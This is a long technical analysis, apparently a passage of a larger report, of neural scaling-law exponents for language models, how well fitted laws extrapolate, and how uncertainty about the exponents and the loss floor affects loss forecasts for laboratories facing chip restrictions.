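The argument about training time concerns softmax, which turns a model's scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a confident prediction requires a large gap between the best token's score and the others. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that learns to copy a more confident one. The copy soon learns the right pattern of scores, and after that it mainly has to enlarge them.

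Let s be the overall size of the scores. Once s is large, the loss on most examples is negligible, and what remains comes from near-ties, where the two best tokens have almost the same score. At size s the copy still fails to separate pairs whose gap is below about 1/s. If small gaps are neither unusually rare nor unusually common, the share of such examples is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Gradient descent changes s at a rate set by the slope of the loss, which gives

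ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ t^(1/3), and L − E ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(−1/3)

This derivation doesn't assume a power law in the data, but the data could still affect the exponent through the near-ties. If the share of gaps smaller than x grew as x^p instead of x, the same steps would give a time exponent of p/(p+2), which is 0.29 for p = 0.8 and 0.375 for p = 1.2. The derivation therefore predicts an exponent of 1/3 only for datasets where this share grows in proportion to x. Liu and colleagues saw the 1/3 law when they gave the small network power-law data, added layers, or switched to images of handwritten digits.

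Liu and colleagues then fitted the loss of the Pythia models at successive checkpoints and found exponents close to 1/3 after the early phase of training. Models of different sizes followed the same curve after each model's final plateau was subtracted, and the OLMo models behaved similarly. The scores of the Pythia models fit the derivation poorly, because they grew at about the predicted rate at first and then stopped, while the loss kept falling at the same pace. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights were still rotating toward better directions, and they acknowledge that their solvable model does not cover this case.

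Time in this theory means the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which is proportional to the number of tokens only if the batch size and learning rate stay fixed. Developers usually raise both for longer runs. If the batch size grows as D^0.3 and the learning rate as the square root of the batch size, the theory's time exponent of 1/3 becomes a data exponent of 0.28, the value reported by Hoffmann and colleagues. So even if the time exponent were universal, β would still depend on the training recipe.

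The argument about width starts from superposition, in which a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so their vectors overlap. When many vectors are spread as evenly as possible across m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the loss of a small network that compresses and recovers features also falls as 1/m for many distributions of feature frequency. In four families of open language models, the width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

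In their simulations, when the frequency of features falls with rank k as k^(−q), the width exponent is roughly the larger of 1 and 2(q − 1), so it stays near 1 up to q = 1.5 and depends on the data above that. If the network instead represents only the most common features and ignores the rest, the exponent is about q − 1, as in the quantization model. Token frequencies in language have q close to 1, so if tokens are the right features to count, language models are well within the range where the exponent is near 1. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the matching exponent supports an interpretation of the output layer but does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

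*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most layers in a deep network do similar work and average out one another's errors. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the total error is about 1/√ℓ. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead followed a smooth path from input to output, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers changed the internal representation by similar small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens, and the changes made by neighbouring layers were almost unrelated. That pattern fits averaging better than a smooth path.

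It is less clear why layers should behave alike. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), an earlier theory of models with linear attention relates the depth exponent to a power law in the data but does not account for the nonlinear attention of practical models.

### How the three laws give one sixth

Liu and Gore add the three parts of the loss together. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so

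L = E + A/m + B/ℓ + K/D^(1/3), with N ≈ 12m²ℓ

where A, B and K are coefficients. For a given N, the loss is lowest when m/ℓ = A/(2B). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and the part of the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3). With β also 1/3, the sum 1/α + 1/β is 6, so γ is 1/6.

The same steps work for any width exponent w and depth exponent d:

1/γ = 2/w + 1/d + 1/β

Width counts twice in the sum because doubling it quadruples the number of parameters. With the universal values, the terms for data, width and depth are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. At the best allocation, finite data, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the same 3:2:1 ratio.

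### How well the fixed exponents survive testing

Liu and Gore fix the exponents in advance in their main fits, but they report fits with free exponents in an appendix. The table also includes the earlier free fit from the paper on depth to the Chinchilla runs, and the α and γ that follow from the formulas above.

| Runs | Width | Depth | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universality prediction | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
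| Chinchilla, about 200 runs | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.161 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.159 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 0.161 |

All three values of γ are within 5 percent of 1/6, which is the best evidence for the universality view. For the Pythia models, free fits of the time exponent range from 0.31 to 0.37. With α at 1/3, this gives a γ between 0.161 and 0.175, so halving the reducible loss takes between 52 and 75 times the compute.

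The agreement depends on which runs are included in the fits. The two Chinchilla fits use overlapping selections from the same reconstructed data, yet their values of β differ by 0.04, about four times the stated error. Liu and Gore removed the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss (a fifth of that grid), because undertrained runs should not yet follow the asymptotic law. They chose how many to drop by minimising the standard errors of the fitted constants. This is a reasonable way to find where a law begins to hold, but it favours the runs that fit the assumed law most closely. Selecting runs by their loss can also bias a fit to the loss.

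Fits to the Farseer grid show how much this can matter. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form to nearly the whole grid and got a γ of 0.127 and a floor of 0.45. Liu and Gore removed 80 runs, fixed the exponents at 1/3, and got a floor of 1.54. The Skaling law lets model size and data interact, which lowers γ further, to 0.072, but Liu and Gore treat such interactions as small corrections that fade in large models.

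The test of the 1/6 exponent is partly circular. To find the best model at each compute budget, they fitted each group of runs with a curve whose exponents were already 1/3, then checked whether the lowest points of those curves fell as C^(−1/6). The lowest points did, with an R² of 0.9995 for Chinchilla and 0.995 for Farseer, but these points come from the fitted curves and are not direct measurements.

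*On the origin of neural scaling laws* makes fewer assumptions and finds more variation in the exponents. It fits a separate data exponent and floor to each model size in the Chinchilla data. Excluding two extreme outliers, the exponents average 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.085, and most lie between 0.3 and 0.6. A universal exponent of 1/3 is within that range but below its centre.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

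Experiments on artificial text support one half of the universality view and count against the other. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trains small transformers to predict random walks on a graph, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring node. The loss falls as a power law even though neither the graph nor the walks contain one. The paper then makes the data steadily more like language, using text generated from a table of how often each token follows another in real text, and text sampled from transformers with one or two layers.

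| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a graph of about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web pages | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As Liu and Gore maintain, a power law in the loss therefore does not require one in the data. But the size exponent halves as the data become more like real language, which contradicts a theory of fixed exponents. The data exponent also settles near 0.5 instead of 1/3. The method of setting a model's initial values matters too, since a more standard method gave a size exponent of 0.35 on the same web pages.

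All these networks were tiny. Those in the main series had two layers, and the universal law should hold only for models that are both wide and deep. The width law alone still implies a range for the size exponent. In the standard-method experiment on web pages, the width m ran from 64 to 2,048 with a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the vocabulary table made up most of the parameters at nearly every size. The parameter count N then grows almost in proportion to m at the small end and faster at the large end, and a loss that falls as 1/m should have a size exponent between about 0.7 and 1. The measured values were 0.29 to 0.46. Text generated from token pairs gave 0.98, which is much closer to the prediction. Either interactions between width and depth dominate in shallow models, or the width law depends on the data more than the superposition experiments suggest.

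### When models learn individual tokens

The data view also implies that a model learns different things at different times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested this in more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on an individual token in a fixed validation text typically stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short interval and levelled off again. The loss on the same token dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds.

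Wang and colleagues call the centre of the drop the token's learning time. The number of tokens with a given learning time falls approximately as a power law as that time increases. When Wang and colleagues replaced every token's drop with one average shape and kept only the learning times, they could still reproduce the slope of the total loss against training steps, amount of data and model size.

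This is strong evidence that the smooth loss curve averages over many separate events, at a scale far beyond the toy problems of Michaud and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about what sets the exponent. Wang and colleagues obtained the learning times from the training runs, not from the text, so the distribution of those times is the shape of the loss curve broken down by token. The softmax argument also implies scattered learning times. In the one-layer network, an example with a gap of Δ between its two best tokens is resolved when s reaches about 1/Δ, at a time proportional to 1/Δ³. Ordinary near-ties are enough to produce a long tail of late examples, even without a power law in the data.

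They also used the learning times to change the training mix, giving more weight to samples with many tokens the model was due to learn in the next stretch of training. Validation loss then fell 11 percent faster. In a longer test, they updated the mix during training, and the speedup settled at about 1.12. A constant speedup changes only the coefficient, so this change to the data left the exponent the same, at least for a model with 290 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens.

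### Phases and regimes

Theories of both kinds allow an exponent to be constant under some conditions and to change under others. In 2024 Paquette and colleagues solved a linear model trained with plain gradient descent and found four main phases, each with its own formulas for the exponents. The phase depends on how quickly the variation in the data and the importance of its features fall off. Ferbach and colleagues' proof that momentum can raise an exponent holds only if a few directions dominate the data strongly enough. Liu's rule for width also has a boundary, because the exponent is the larger of 1 and 2(q − 1). To apply these theories to language models, we would need to know which side of such a boundary the models are on and whether larger budgets move them across it. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the Chinchilla form conflicts with some of the results from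 the linear model.

Liu and Gore reconcile their view with that of Cagnetta and colleagues by dividing training into two regimes. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponents depend on the data. That would explain why a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 matches early training. Later, the predictions become peaked and the 1/3 law applies. The Pythia checkpoints fit this account, since their early losses lie off the curve that describes the rest.

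The reconciliation requires the loss to fall faster in the later regime, which is difficult if the earlier exponent reflects a limit on what a model can learn from the text. If both mechanisms limit the same model, with one part of its reducible loss falling as D^(−0.185) and another as D^(−1/3), the slower part dominates at large D. The curve would then flatten, as the broken power law of Ferbach and colleagues does with compute, whereas Liu and Gore need it to steepen.

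Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of a dataset may limit what any language model can achieve, but they do not claim that the limit holds in general. In toy problems, convolutional networks learned faster than the theory allows. The statistics could also change at longer distances, as they do in WikiText, where the correlations between tokens follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. If the correlations faded more slowly at long range, with a c of 0.40 instead of 0.94, the predicted data exponent would rise to 1/3. The agreement would then depend on the text, because a corpus with different long-range correlations would have a different exponent.

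### Where the two views predict different results

An experiment could distinguish the two views by changing only the training text. Researchers would train the same grid of models, with one tokenizer and one recipe, on corpora with very different values of h and c, and record the predicted data exponent for each corpus beforehand. If the language-statistics theory is right, a thousandfold increase in data should shrink the reducible loss 3.6-fold on text like TinyStories and 2.6-fold on text like WikiText. If the universality view is right, it should shrink tenfold on both. The runs would have to continue well past the point where predictions become peaked, since Liu and Gore accept that exponents can depend on the data before then.

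The main obstacle is again the uncertain loss floor. Text sampled from a trained language model avoids this problem because the floor is the generating model's own average loss on that text. Researchers could sample corpora from several generators with different long-range correlations, measure each floor directly, and leave all the exponents free when fitting.

Existing experiments are similar to this one but do not settle the question. Ardalani and colleagues found exponents that differed between corpora, but their fits determined the loss floors poorly. If β really varied from 0.14 to 0.19 while α stayed at 0.34, γ would vary by about 20 percent, more than Brandfonbrener and colleagues found between any two of their six corpora.

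Changing the output layer while keeping the text the same would also test the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could use the hierarchy among tokens to avoid spreading its probabilities over the whole vocabulary at once. Its predictions might then no longer be peaked enough for the 1/3 law, in which case the time exponent should change. The data theories give no reason to expect such a change.

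## What does uncertainty about the exponent do to forecasts under chip restrictions?

A laboratory that loses most of its chips will finish with a higher pretraining loss than it planned, and how much higher depends on the compute exponent γ. If nothing else changes, the published values of γ agree closely enough to give a fair estimate of the effect of a tenfold cut. Real forecasts are less reliable because errors in the loss floor E can affect them more than errors in γ, and because a laboratory short of chips will change its methods, which changes some of the fitted constants.

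### What a cut in compute does to the loss

On the compute-optimal frontier, the reducible loss at compute C equals K·C^(−γ). Dividing the compute by R therefore multiplies the reducible loss by R^γ, and dividing the reducible loss by h takes h^(1/γ) times the compute.

| γ | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Rise in reducible loss with 10 times less compute | With 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
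| 0.12 | 322× | 32% | 74% |
| 0.154 | 90× | 43% | 103% |
| 0.178 | 49× | 51% | 127% |

The three exponents come from the refit of OpenAI's GPT-4 plot, the original Chinchilla constants and the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. After a tenfold cut in compute, the reducible loss is only 14 percent higher with the highest exponent than with the lowest. The compute needed to halve the reducible loss varies more than sixfold across the three, because it depends on 1/γ. Uncertainty about the exponent therefore affects forecasts of loss from a given amount of compute much less than forecasts of the compute needed to reach a target loss.

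The effect of a compute cut on total loss looks small. Suppose a laboratory expected a run to reach a loss of 2.0, with a floor of 1.69, then received a tenth of the planned compute. The run would end at a loss of 2.10, 2.13 or 2.16 with the three exponents in the table.

But small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At a loss of 2.0, an error of 2 percent is 0.04 nats, about an eighth of the reducible loss. With γ at 0.154, lowering the loss from 2.04 to 2.00 takes 2.2 times the compute, and lowering it from 2.00 to 1.96 takes 2.5 times. A 2 percent error in loss would therefore put an analyst's estimate of a laboratory's compute off by more than a factor of two.

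### When the floor is uncertain as well

These figures hold E at 1.69. In fits to real runs, a higher floor comes with a higher exponent, and the two have opposite effects on the total loss. The earlier example shows how much this matters. Its two runs had losses of 3.0 and 2.0, and the second used 10,000 times the compute of the first. Suppose the laboratory now plans a run with 100 times the compute of the second, but a restriction limits it to 10 times.

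| Assumed floor E | γ | Rise in reducible loss | Planned loss | Loss after the cut | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 11% | 1.63 | 1.81 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.075 | 19% | 1.71 | 1.84 | 0.13 |
| 1.69 | 0.156 | 43% | 1.84 | 1.91 | 0.07 |
| 1.82 | 0.204 | 60% | 1.89 | 1.93 | 0.04 |

All four curves pass through the same two measured losses, but the compute cut raises loss by four times as many nats on the first as on the last. The curve with the highest exponent has the largest proportional rise in reducible loss but the smallest absolute rise, because little reducible loss is left at that scale. A forecaster who adopts a higher γ but keeps the old floor will predict that the restriction raises loss more, although the data behind the new γ imply that it raises loss less.

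The curves agree better when a restriction limits the laboratory to a scale it has already tested. At a tenth of the larger run's compute, they give losses between 2.11 and 2.21, and the laboratory may already have measured the loss of a run that size. Most of the uncertainty about the gap between a restricted laboratory and its rivals therefore comes from forecasting the rivals' next runs, which lie outside the measured range.

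*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* (2022) made a similar comparison soon after the Chinchilla paper came out, between a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 and the Chinchilla curve. With the constants it gives, the two differ by no more than about 0.05 nats between 10^19 and 10^22 operations, but at 10^25 the power law gives a loss of 1.48 and the Chinchilla curve gives 1.85. The assumed floor matters less in very small experiments, where the loss is far above any plausible floor. Gundlach and colleagues varied it from 1.6 to 2.2 and found relatively little effect on their exponents, because their models had losses of 4.4 and above.

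### How well fits predict larger runs

Videau and colleagues measured extrapolation errors on the Farseer grid. They sorted its runs into 14 groups, each with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, and held back the eight runs with the most compute in each group. They fitted several formulas to the remaining runs and predicted the losses of the 112 held-back runs. For comparison, they also fitted a separate power law with a floor to each group, the method that DeepSeek used. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss.

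| Formula | 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter | 10 to 40 | 56 to 158 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power law for each ratio | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Chinchilla form | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer law (nine constants) | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Skaling law | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The separate power laws predicted best between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, close to the best split between parameters and tokens, and the Chinchilla form did worst in that range. On a loss curve with a floor of 1.69 and an exponent γ of 0.154, at a loss of 2.0, a 0.77 percent error in predicted loss corresponds to a 1.4-fold error in compute, and a 3.47 percent error corresponds to a four- to fivefold one.

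A company that keeps its ratio fixed can thus forecast its next run well without knowing α and β. However, the test extrapolates over only a short range of compute. Neighbouring model sizes in the grid differ by about 19 percent, and compute at a fixed ratio grows as the square of model size. If the runs in each group have that spacing, the largest hidden run used about 16 times the compute of the largest fitted one. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated over a factor of 10,000 in compute.

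Videau and colleagues also predicted runs larger than the grids in both model size and data. For their own grid, three such runs used about 10^22 operations, ten times as many as the largest run available for fitting. The average error on these runs was 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla form and 0.7 percent for the Skaling law. When they fitted only the fifth of the grid that used the least compute, the errors rose to 14.6 percent for the Chinchilla form and 1.2 percent for the Skaling law. On Farseer, fits to the full grid gave similar errors, 2.5 percent for the Chinchilla form and 2.3 percent for the Skaling law, but fits to only the low-compute runs gave 9.8 and 1.5 percent.

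A laboratory short of chips can run only small experiments, much like the small runs used for these fits. For such a laboratory, the choice of formula may matter more than the exact exponent. The Skaling law, which gave the better forecasts, also had lower exponents. But a forecast ten times beyond the data mainly tests the slope of the total loss, and a different pair of loss floor and exponent could produce the same slope.

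### A forecast that started from a scaling law

The best-known attempt to turn the Chinchilla law into a long-range forecast was Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023. It estimated when developers would have enough compute to train an AI that could transform the economy. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* sets the threshold for such an AI at a model whose scientific writing a human judge can't tell from a scientist's until the judge has read a certain number of tokens, k.

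The reducible loss links that threshold to compute. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, each token gives an ideal judge about L − E nats of evidence about who wrote it. Moving from even odds to 90 percent certainty takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats, so the ideal judge needs about 2.2/(L − E) tokens. Human judges are slower by some factor s. The required reducible loss is therefore

L − E = 2.2·s/k

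and the compute needed to reach it grows as (k/s)^(1/γ).

Epoch AI took both k and s from internal polls. With k at the middle of its range, about 21,000 tokens, and s at its median of 53, the required reducible loss is 0.0055 nats. Different fits to the same Chinchilla runs give loss floors between 1.69 and 1.89, a spread 36 times as large as that target. Reaching the target would take about 3 × 10^34 operations with the published Chinchilla constants and about 8 × 10^31 with the corrected constants, over 300 times fewer. Raising k tenfold multiplies the requirement by about 3 million if the exponent γ is 0.154 and by about 400,000 if it is 0.178.

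Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the scaling law by drawing α and β from normal distributions centred on Hoffmann's values, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives γ a standard deviation of about 0.018. That range is reasonable, but Epoch AI does not mention any correlation between the exponents and the coefficients. In a model with 10 billion parameters, lowering α by 0.05 triples the size term of the loss. Epoch AI set A, the coefficient of that term, at 306 with a standard deviation of 25, so varying A does little to offset the change. Many of the simulated curves must therefore contradict losses that laboratories have already measured.

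In their extrapolation from LSTMs to modern transformers, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent either way. When they kept the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, their highest estimate of the efficiency gain was 74 times the lowest. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, the estimates ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Anyone computing an error range for γ therefore has to adjust the coefficient along with it.

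The Direct Approach was also sensitive to its other inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the default median date in May 2023 was 2036. A later version gave 2029. Between the two, Epoch AI listed revisions to investment, algorithmic progress and the treatment of the compute threshold, but none to the scaling law. In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis varied k and s within ranges it considered plausible, which moved the median decades later.

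Convergence Analysis then replaced the scaling-law constants in Epoch AI's code, which doesn't fully match the interactive model. The corrected constants brought the forecast forward, and the constants from the fit that kept the five unusual runs brought it forward much further. The order of the forecasts follows the size of γ in the three fits. The first correction also raised the predicted loss for Chinchilla's own budget. The Direct Approach depends only on the distance between a run's loss and the floor, so raising the floor makes every run look closer to the goal even though it raises the predicted loss. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, an early post on the method, describes it as very speculative and most likely to turn out useless.

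### Which constants survive a change of policy?

Even a scaling law that extrapolates well can fail when a government changes the conditions under which laboratories work. The economist Robert Lucas raised the same problem for economic policy in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, by Lucas and Sargent, explains it by distinguishing two kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast extends patterns in past data, and the forecaster doesn't need to understand what produces them. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a government adopts a particular policy, so the forecaster has to know which parameters will stay the same under that policy. Economists call these parameters structural.

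Lucas and Sargent's example was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Models from the late 1960s predicted that the United States could sustain 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation. In the 1970s, inflation was high and unemployment was the highest since the 1930s. The models had assumed that people form expectations by simple rules, but workers and firms change their expectations when policy changes.

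A good fit to past data is no defence against this argument. But Lucas and Sargent accepted that whether a given model is structural is an empirical question, and that stable parameters through earlier disruptions would weaken their objection. According to Sergi, Keynesian economists replied that the parameters of their models had in fact stayed stable in the 1970s.

A forecast of the loss of a laboratory's next run under its present plans is unconditional, while a forecast of the loss after a chip restriction is conditional. The parallel with economics is only partial, because gradient descent has no expectations that could change in response to a restriction. The same transformer, trained with the same recipe on the same text, reaches the same loss whoever owns the chips. Any reaction to the restriction comes from developers, who choose the recipe, the text and the split between parameters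 and tokens.

In principle, if the training and test text come from the same source and the tokenizer stays the same, the floor E reflects how unpredictable that text is, and export rules cannot change it. In practice, a laboratory may change its training mixture or its test text, which moves the floor. The fitted E is also an imperfect estimate of the true floor because it absorbs errors in the formula.

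Coefficients are clearly not structural, so they can change in response to chip restrictions. Better optimizers, cleaner data and new architectures mostly work by lowering them, and a laboratory that cannot buy more chips has a strong incentive to look for such improvements. Anyone who uses today's K to forecast a restricted laboratory's loss two years from now is assuming that the laboratory will stop improving its methods.

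Among the fitted constants, the exponent γ has the best evidence of stability under the kinds of change that laboratories have usually made. It hardly changed with the optimizer in the transformer experiments, and it was almost the same for web corpora and general mixtures. But it rose when developers replaced LSTMs with transformers, and in some measurements it changed by 10 to 25 percent with different training text. A restriction that leads laboratories to adopt a very different architecture could therefore change γ.

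The laboratory chooses how to split compute between parameters N and training tokens D, so the split is the part most likely to change. Scaling laws of the form L(N, D) allow for this, while a curve of loss against compute alone has the developer's splitting rule built in. If the laboratory keeps a fixed ratio of R tokens per parameter, then under the Chinchilla form, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term falls as C^(−0.17) and the data term as C^(−0.14). R affects the coefficients of the two terms but neither exponent. If a memory shortage leads the laboratory to train a smaller model for longer, the old loss-compute curve will have the wrong coefficients even though α, β, A and B are unchanged.

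After a single tenfold cut in compute, the split between model size and training tokens has a fairly small effect on the reducible loss. The loss rises by 43 percent with the best new split, by 50 percent if the laboratory keeps the model size and trains on a tenth of the tokens, and by 54 percent if it keeps the number of tokens and shrinks the model tenfold.

The problem is larger for a laboratory that wants the best split of compute between parameters and tokens at a scale it has never tried. Videau and colleagues estimated that split from the Farseer losses without fitting a scaling law, by finding where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens lower the loss equally. These estimates and the Skaling law give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter when extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the grid. The Chinchilla form, fitted to the same grid, gives about 380.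 On the original Chinchilla constants, a ratio wrong by a factor of ten wastes about a third of the compute.

Videau and colleagues also found that, as compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter falls in the Farseer fit but rises in their own grid.

### When the gain from a better method depends on scale

If a laboratory responds to a shortage with a better method that has the same exponent as the old one, a forecaster can simply credit it with M times its real compute, where M is the compute multiplier. If the exponents differ, this fails. Let the old method have constants K₁ and γ₁ and the new one K₂ and γ₂, with the same floor. They reach equal losses when

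K₁·C₁^(−γ₁) = K₂·C₂^(−γ₂)

Solving for C₁ and dividing by C₂ gives

M = C₁/C₂ = (K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₁) · C₂^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

With γ₁ = 0.15 and γ₂ = 0.16, M grows as C₂^0.067, or about 1.6-fold over three orders of magnitude. The standard error of γ in the best refit of the Chinchilla runs is 0.007 to 0.010, so a study could easily miss a difference this small or get its direction wrong. A forecaster who made either error would misestimate M by a factor of 1.6 or more at a scale a thousand times larger.

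The same formula applies when compute falls. If a laboratory using the new method loses 99.9 percent of its compute, its effective compute, measured in units of the old method, falls about 1,600-fold rather than 1,000-fold, because it also loses part of the method's advantage.

The move from Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's is a real example of a multiplier that varies with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan's rule. For a run with compute C under the old rule, they calculated how many times less compute the best split needs for the same loss:

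M(C) = 1.85 × 10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in brackets are the size and data parts of the loss under Kaplan's rule, and the outer power is 1/γ. The table lists the values of this formula and the results of the same calculation with the corrected Chinchilla constants.

| Compute of the run under Kaplan's rule | M, original constants | M, corrected constants |
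|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 7.8 |
| 10^25 | 46 | 17 |

The two rules are almost equally good at around 10^19 operations. The compute multiplier from switching rules then grows with the budget C, even though α and β stay the same. At very large C it grows as C^0.508, which Gundlach and colleagues offer as an approximation from about 10^23 operations. At 10^23 operations, the approximation gives 3.0, less than half the value of the full formula, because the size term is still large enough to matter. At 10^25 operations, the multiplier is nearly three times as large with the original exponents as with the corrected ones.

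A laboratory that tested the two rules at 10^20 operations would have found a gain of 10 to 20 percent and might have ignored it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute make such improvements harder to discover as well as less valuable. They warn that energy constraints, chip supply or regulation could slow algorithmic progress. The formula supports this for methods whose advantage grows with scale, but it is uncertain how many future methods will be of that kind. The paper's main historical evidence, the gap between LSTMs and transformers, is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude.

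The same result affects forecasts that include a yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The Direct Approach took its rate from computer vision, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and adjusted it for language models, but didn't make it depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs when compute rises along its historical path. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the yearly rate of improvement is zero. A forecaster who applied the 63 percent rate to a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing would include gains that depended on that growth.

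### A laboratory short of chips

Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

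The reported effect concerns time, which is not a variable in any of the scaling laws. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run, so a laboratory with half as many chips can train for twice as long and reach the same loss later. A scaling law can still estimate how much higher a delayed laboratory's loss would be than its rivals'. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. A laboratory one year behind this trend, using the same methods as its rivals, would have a reducible loss 18 percent higher than theirs if γ is 0.12, 24 percent higher if it is 0.154 and 29 percent higher if it is 0.178.

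Longer training can't make up for a large and permanent shortage, so the laboratory would also need better methods. Canceling a tenfold cut would take a compute multiplier of 10, which at γ = 0.154 means lowering K by 30 percent. Gundlach and colleagues collected rough multipliers from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, about 1.7 for better tokenizers and at most 3 for better data. These multiply to about 10, but Gundlach and colleagues consider the last two highly uncertain, and in their own experiments the gains from separate improvements overlapped. A leading laboratory will also have adopted many of these methods before any restriction.

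Which multiplier matters depends on what is being forecast. Every improvement that the restricted laboratory adopts affects its own loss. In a forecast of the gap between it and an unrestricted rival, an improvement that both adopt cancels out if it only lowers K, but widens the gap if it raises γ, because the rival uses it at a larger scale. The restricted laboratory narrows the gap only with methods that its rival lacks or that work better at small budgets.

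Better data filtering also complicates the forecast. If the laboratory filters its training text and measures loss on a held-out part of the same text, the loss can fall just because the text has become more predictable. A fit to the new losses would have a different floor and probably a different exponent, even if the models were no better at predicting ordinary text. An outsider would need losses on a fixed test text from before and after the change to tell whether the filter had made up for lost compute.

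Published fits from Chinese laboratories are of limited help. DeepSeek's fit covers only one ratio of tokens to parameters, and outsiders had to read its losses off a plot. The Farseer grid, from a group that includes the Chinese company StepFun, is far more useful because the losses of all its runs are public, but the fits described earlier give values of γ from 0.07 to 0.17 on that grid.

With those two exponents, a tenfold cut in compute raises the reducible loss by 18 or 47 percent. The fit with the lower exponent also has the lower floor, which leaves much more reducible loss, so the forecasts of total loss may be closer together than these percentages suggest. The two fits agree on the grid itself, which goes up to 4.1 × 10^21 operations, but a forecast for a run of 10^25 operations depends on which fit is right.

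Neither DeepSeek's fit nor the Farseer grid can show whether γ is structural in Lucas's sense, because each describes one recipe at one time. A direct check would compare fits from the same laboratory before and after it lost access to chips, using the same test text, tokenizer and method of counting compute. If only the coefficients had changed, forecasters could keep the old exponent and focus on estimating the multiplier. If the exponent had changed too, they would need a new fit from the restricted laboratory's runs, which would have to be small.
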